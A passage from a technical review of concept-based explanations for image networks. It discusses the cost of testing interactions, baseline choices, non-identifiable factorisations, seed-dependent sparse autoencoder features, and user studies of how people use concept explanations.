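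Some of the common sets were strange. CLIP's sets for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and its sets for ships included a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The paper treats such sets as signs of spurious reasoning, but they could also come from poor concept vectors. The paper suggests that errors in the linear map might explain why VGG19 had the least plausible results. The sets also explain a predicted class, so studying how a concept forms would require replacing that class with a threshold on the strength of a later concept.

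### The cost of testing combinations

The number of combinations doubles with every added part. Zhang and colleagues could not test every combination of the 25 blocks in their grid, since that would take about 34 million runs per photograph. A list of 300 concepts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. The search for sufficient sets therefore stopped after ten hours, and one version considered only sets of up to two concepts.

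Measuring only the interactions between pairs is feasible. For 20 early concepts, this means measuring the later concept's strength with all of them present, with each one removed, and with each pair removed. That takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs per image, compared with about a million for every combination. The result describes each pair only when all other concepts are present, and it would miss interactions among three or more. In the three-part car, it would give −1 for every pair, which would suggest that any single part is enough.

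### What counts as absent

Every measure that removes a part must replace it with something. One can set a strength to zero, or use the average value, which is what Deng and colleagues usually do for image patches.

In the car example, the average strength of each part is 0.5. If "absent" means 0.5 instead of 0, the interaction term becomes y(1,1) − y(1,0.5) − y(0.5,1) + y(0.5,0.5):

- Both needed: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0
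- Either enough: 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0
- Average: 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0

The one measure that showed how the parts combine now gives the same result for all three rules, even though the network is the same and only the definition of "absent" has changed.

Ren and colleagues call the best choice of baseline an open problem. They start from the average value of each input and adjust it slightly to make the explanation as sparse as possible. The resulting explanations are shorter but not necessarily faithful, and their sparsity is weaker evidence about the network because the baseline was chosen to increase it.

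### Correlated concepts and unnatural activations

Photographs rarely show a car's body without wheels. Suppose the wheel and body strengths were equal in every training image. A network could then compute car strength as the smaller of the two, the larger or their average, and the result would be the same on every photograph, even though the interaction terms would be 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Removing the wheel would distinguish these networks, but it creates activations that never occurred in training, and a network's behaviour on them may have no bearing on how it handles real cars.

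Removal can also give misleading results because concept vectors overlap. Suppose a layer has two activations, the wheel vector is (1, 0) and the body vector is (0.6, 0.8). For activations of (1, 0.5), multiplying by each vector gives a strength of 1 for both concepts. Subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the wheel vector leaves (0, 0.5), which lowers the body strength from 1 to 0.4. Removing the body likewise lowers the wheel strength to 0.4. Under the average rule, each removal then leaves a car strength of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The interaction term is therefore 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, which makes it look as if each part's effect depends on the other, even though the rule only adds their contributions.

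The 2026 paper on abductive and contrastive explanations proposes an erasure method that holds the other concepts' strengths fixed. Here it would change the activations to (0, 1.25), which keeps the body strength at 1. But the second activation would be two and a half times its original value, and the network may never have produced such a combination. One of the paper's other erasure methods first rebuilds the activations from a few concepts. On VGG19, this step often changed the prediction before anything had been erased, so the researchers dropped the method for that network.

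### Where the parts are

The three rules assume that the car strength depends only on how much wheel and how much body an image contains. But the car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows above and wheels below. A photograph of a car and a collage with the wheels on the roof could both have w = b = 1 but very different car strengths, in which case no rule based on w and b alone could be correct.

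Methods that average activations over all locations, as Fel and colleagues do in CRAFT, discard the concepts' positions at the start. Zhang and colleagues keep the positions because their parts are blocks of the image, but they lose the distinction between concepts within a block. One could keep both by treating "wheel in the lower half" and "wheel in the upper half" as separate concepts, but that would double the number of parts and square the number of combinations. For a list of ten concepts, the combinations would increase from 1,024 to more than a million.

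## Do the explanations hold across datasets, runs and readers?

Even an accurate link weight between "curve" and "wheel" is useful only if a second researcher, using different photographs or a different random starting point, would find the same two concepts. People must also be able to tell what those concepts are.

### Changing the labelled images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same ResNet18, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, twice. They took concept labels first from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then from Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden, the larger collection that Network Dissection uses.

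The simplest of the three methods learns a weighted sum of labelled concepts that approximates the network's predictions. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave concepts including tire and dog. The method can only use concepts labelled in the dataset, so a poorly matching concept may be the best one available.

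Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 123 channels with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the channels got very different labels. One was a "pool table" detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a "horse" detector with Pascal (0.171). The channel might respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this explains most cases, because the IoU for the other dataset's concept was usually below 0.04, the threshold for a detector. But IoU also depends on how common a concept is. If a channel's mask covers 100,000 pixels in a dataset that contains only 1,000 pixels of horse, the IoU is at most 0.01, even if the mask includes every horse pixel. Both labels could therefore be correct but incomplete.

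Concept activation vectors (CAVs) also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. "Ceiling" reached 0.27, while "rock" was slightly negative. If the vectors have 512 entries, one for each channel in ResNet18's last block, random directions would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.08 is little better than chance. Yet the classifiers recognised their concepts well within each dataset. Part of the disagreement may come from using classifier vectors, which also depend on whatever else varies in the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in the datasets' content, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

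They recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few image collections have concept labels. They tested these methods on only one scene network, so the size of the effect may differ for other networks. A link weight based on CAVs is at least as exposed to the problem, because changing the images can alter the concepts at both ends of the link.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

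If a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, as an explanation might suggest, it should be good at recognising bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts from the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it. They adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

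The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. On a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

An explanation might still pick out the few easy concepts, so they also looked at the five most important concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) found for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

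| Concept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

But the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained to recognise scenes, whereas the linear classifiers had to find each concept in features learned for another purpose. Features from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either. A network could also use a bathtub detector too unreliable to score well alone. Toilets, at 39.9%, are nearly as easy to recognise as bathrooms, so the network could plausibly use them to recognise bathrooms. This is much less plausible for screen doors, which may only be correlated with bathrooms in the labelled images.

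### Why a factorisation has more than one answer

Discovery methods avoid labels but face a different ambiguity. CRAFT, for example, approximates a table of activations by a product, UWᵀ, where W holds the concept vectors and U their strengths. For any matrix R that has an inverse,

UWᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Wᵀ)

The right-hand side describes a new set of concepts, each a mixture of the old ones, with strengths that compensate exactly. Both sets give the same reconstruction, so we cannot use its error to determine which is right. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only the matrices R that leave no negative numbers in either table. This sometimes, but not always, rules out every genuine mixture.

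The choice can greatly change the contributions. In the earlier example where every crop showed both parts, the wheel vector was (2, 1, 0) and the window vector was (0, 1, 3). With the car weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.7), a crop with a wheel strength of 2 and a window strength of 1 has a logit of 5.5, of which wheels contribute 3.2 and windows 2.3. The alternative concepts, "mostly wheel" and "mostly window", fit the same crops perfectly but contribute 5.5 and 0. A link from "curve" to "wheel" would also change, since "mostly wheel" is a different target.

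### When the right concepts can be recovered

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues worked out conditions that remove this ambiguity. They assume that a fixed number of true components, such as an object's size and colour, generate each image, and that the network stores these components as directions in a layer. A method identifies the components if it is certain to return one direction for each, in any order and at any scale.

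| Method | Conditions on the true components |
| --- | --- |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances, and stored at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent, with at most one following a bell curve |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Small changes in different components alter different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Small changes alter the pixels in perpendicular ways, and their relative sizes vary between images |

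The first two methods require concepts to be independent or at least uncorrelated, which is unrealistic for wheels and car windows. The last two, which Leemann and colleagues introduced, allow any correlation short of a perfect one. They search for directions whose gradients with respect to the pixels fall in separate regions, or are at least perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients alone are not enough to identify the concepts. For example, if "left sky" and "right sky" always affect their pixels equally strongly, "upper sky" and "lower sky" would meet the condition just as well.

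On simple generated images, each new method recovered the components perfectly when its conditions held and failed when they did not. A small convolutional classifier of coloured 3D shapes was more difficult. With a score of 1 for a perfect one-to-one match, ICA reached 0.65 when the components were independent, compared with 0.37 for disjoint mechanisms. When the researchers made the colours of the floor and background moderately correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 and disjoint mechanisms did best with 0.39. The best method therefore depends on how the true concepts are correlated, which a user without labels cannot easily measure. (A perfect score is usually out of reach anyway, because the network does not store every component as a direction.)

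Two of the assumptions are a particular problem for studying how concepts combine. The proofs require as many directions as components, so they do not cover superposition. They also require concepts to be disjoint, but a concept shares pixels with its parts, as a wheel does with a curve in its outline.

### Concepts that change between training runs

Sparse autoencoders are designed to handle superposition, but the concepts they learn depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 concepts on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared just 30% of their concepts. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's concepts as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

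Fel, Lubana and colleagues found a similar problem in vision. To compare two runs, they paired each concept in one with a concept in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. This average was 0.54 for TopK autoencoders on the vision transformer DINOv2. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts recur and half are new. It could equally mean that nearly every concept has a partner that resembles it only loosely. In their example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another, where the closest match scored 0.58.

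Their archetypal autoencoders restrict the concept vectors. The method first summarises the activations by 32,000 k-means centres, C, and then builds the concept vectors as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the centres. The term Λ allows small departures from these averages. With this constraint, similarity between runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93, while the share of variation explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Two variants of NMF were just as stable but explained much less of the variation.

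Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal runs were never really independent. Every run used the same centres, and W started out by assigning one centre to each concept, so the concept vectors in any two runs were identical before training began. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, measuring the distance between two runs as 1 minus the average similarity:

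| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared starting point was more stable than the archetypal one, so the archetypal constraint was not needed for this agreement. Fixing the starting point makes a method repeatable, but it doesn't show that other starting points would lead to the same concepts.

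Brzozowski and Chung also question the measure. If activations have a large average, vectors close to it point in similar directions whatever they represent. In DINOv2, subtracting the average reduced the typical similarity between two k-means centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel, Lubana and colleagues describe a step that would have removed this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code. The published 0.93 may therefore be too high even for runs with a shared start.

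It is less certain whether the constraint helps when runs have different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung tested this only on a small language model, where the distance between archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders. Their vision test covers one class of image, and they did not try other settings. The objection also does not affect the archetypal method's other results, such as its success at separating the objects in collages.

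Unstable concepts may matter less than we would expect from how many there are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, another language model. They counted a concept as reappearing in a second run if that run had a vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. The average concept reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The reconstruction depended mostly on the stable concepts, and removing unstable ones barely affected it, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

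The unstable concepts also tended to lie in the same subspace in every run, although the autoencoders seem to learn different directions within it. If vision networks behave similarly, a link between two subspaces might be repeatable even when links between single directions are not.

A link between two concepts can reappear in a new run only if both concepts do. If each concept reappears in 75% of runs, independently of the other, both reappear in only 56%. With Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30%, the result is 9%. The two studies used different models and numbers of concepts, so these results are not a range for any one network. A researcher could train several autoencoders on each layer and publish only the links whose two concepts keep reappearing. Without this check, a link's weight may be reported to two decimal places even though the concepts it connects may not reappear in another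 run.

### Predicting the network from its explanation

Even a perfectly stable concept is of little use if the explanation doesn't help people predict the network's answers. The utility benchmark that Fel, Picard and colleagues used for CRAFT measures this directly. Participants first study images together with the network's predictions and explanations, and try to work out what drives the predictions. They then predict the network's answers on new images, over three sessions. Their accuracy is compared with that of people who saw no explanations.

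Besides the husky and fox tasks, the benchmark includes a network that classifies leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

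The highest possible ratio depends on how accurate people were without explanations. On huskies and wolves, they were right about 62% of the time, which limits the score to 1.62. CRAFT raised accuracy to 94%, close to that limit. On leaves, people were already right 75% of the time, which limits the score to 1.33. CRAFT raised accuracy to 86%, but the best heatmaps did almost as well. The control scores differ from 1 by up to 0.06, so a gap of 0.02 between two methods means little.

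No method clearly helped with the foxes. People were right 60% of the time without explanations, 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE. The last two scores are about what they would get by guessing between two answers. The concepts seem to have drawn people's attention to features that did not determine the network's mistakes.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to work through explanations of different lengths. Participants saw ten images and marked which concepts from a list were present in each. The computer used their answers to update the scores of four possible classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. A separate group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

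| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the class that scored highest based on a participant's answers matched the network's choice. The researchers used only images where correct answers would have given the right class, so every error came from misjudging which concepts were present. In practice, the explanations are sometimes wrong too. Concepts had only a small advantage over example images, which took less time, and accuracy varied widely between participants.

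When the same people chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each was correct, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit reflects people's preferences more than the point where understanding starts to decline, since recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8. Studies of links between concepts would need their own limit. Based on the averages for ResNet50, a four-layer Visual Concept Connectome has about 27 concepts, within the limit of 32, but may have around 80 links.

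### Trusting the explanation too much

People can follow an explanation without checking it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested concept bottleneck models with experts and lay people. Experts who could not correct the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they must have accepted a wrong answer in at least about 11% of cases. Those who could correct the concepts agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time and were more accurate.

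Corrections worked less well for lay people. The corrections made every group agree with the model more often, but improved accuracy only for the group with a less accurate model. The study suggests that people who are unsure may simply follow the model.

Another user study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), looked at cases where the model's final answer was correct but some of its displayed concepts were wrong. In one condition, the wrong concepts had almost no effect on people's accuracy. Those participants may have judged the final answer on its merits, or they may have paid little attention to the concepts. Ignoring the concepts doesn't reduce accuracy when the model's answer is right, so cases with a wrong answer would better test whether people read them.

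Because such studies are slow, some researchers use language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may work out the likely answer from the input alone, without using the explanation. Its accuracy then doesn't measure how much the explanation helped.

### Names written by language models

Language models now also name the concepts. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues gave GPT-4o the six images that best represented each channel of a VGG16 network and asked it what pattern the images shared. GPT-4o then described where the pattern appeared in a new photograph and how it supported the network's prediction.

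Twenty-one volunteers rated the results for eight photographs. For the most relevant channel in each photograph, they agreed that the explanation was useful in 92% of their answers, compared with only 56% to 58% for the next four channels. The volunteers judged whether the text fitted the pictures, which doesn't test whether the channel responds to the concept it is named after.

A channel's name can be misleading. GPT-4o named one channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but in a photograph of a cheeseburger the channel responded to French fries. The model's explanation was that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. A simpler explanation is that the channel responds to long parallel shapes of any material. The instructions made the mismatch easy to explain away, because they allowed a concept to match if it looked like the highlighted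 object or even if it often appeared with it. Testing the channel on photographs of metal rods and wooden blocks would show whether "wooden" belongs in the name.

A channel with a short, fluent name may also respond to a mixture of things. Suppose 80% of the images that activate a channel most strongly show cats and 20% show the fronts of cars. Six of these images drawn at random would all show cats about 26% of the time, and "cat face" would then seem to fit perfectly. Including images that activate the channel moderately makes the mixture easier to spot. It also helps to let people answer "no pattern", as *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) did in its study of 72 people. *ConEx* checks whether different people describe the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words, so a vague name such as "object"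 would not score well.

Agreement between people and a naming model can look better than it is. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), MiniGPT-v2, a model that describes images, proposed five concepts for each set of photographs, and the researchers added five random ones. Of the concepts that people accepted, 82.8% were the model's, and people accepted 7.4% of the random concepts. If both figures come from the same answers, people accepted only about 36% of the model's concepts. They saw ten photographs from each set, so some of the rejected concepts may have appeared in photographs they didn't see.

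Plausible names are not evidence that a concept is stable or even learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained language models still received plausible descriptions. Choosing the names in advance doesn't solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Raman and colleagues in which concept bottleneck models still gave values for concepts that the researchers had completely covered up, so a unit named "wing" may be responding to the rest of the bird.

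### Finding and repairing a shortcut

An imperfect concept name can still lead someone to a real fault. In an example from Leemann and colleagues, a ResNet50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, a carved pumpkin with a light inside. The concept explanation pointed to darkness, and most of the training images of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. The network probably relied on darkness as a shortcut, but the example does not include a repair. One could add daylight images of jack-o'-lanterns to the training set and check whether the network made fewer such mistakes.

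Rajaram and colleagues repaired a CLIP network by removing the channels it used to read text, which raised its accuracy on falsely labelled traffic lights from 3% to 87%. The improvement is strong evidence that those channels mattered, whatever they are called and even if another method would have divided the layer differently.
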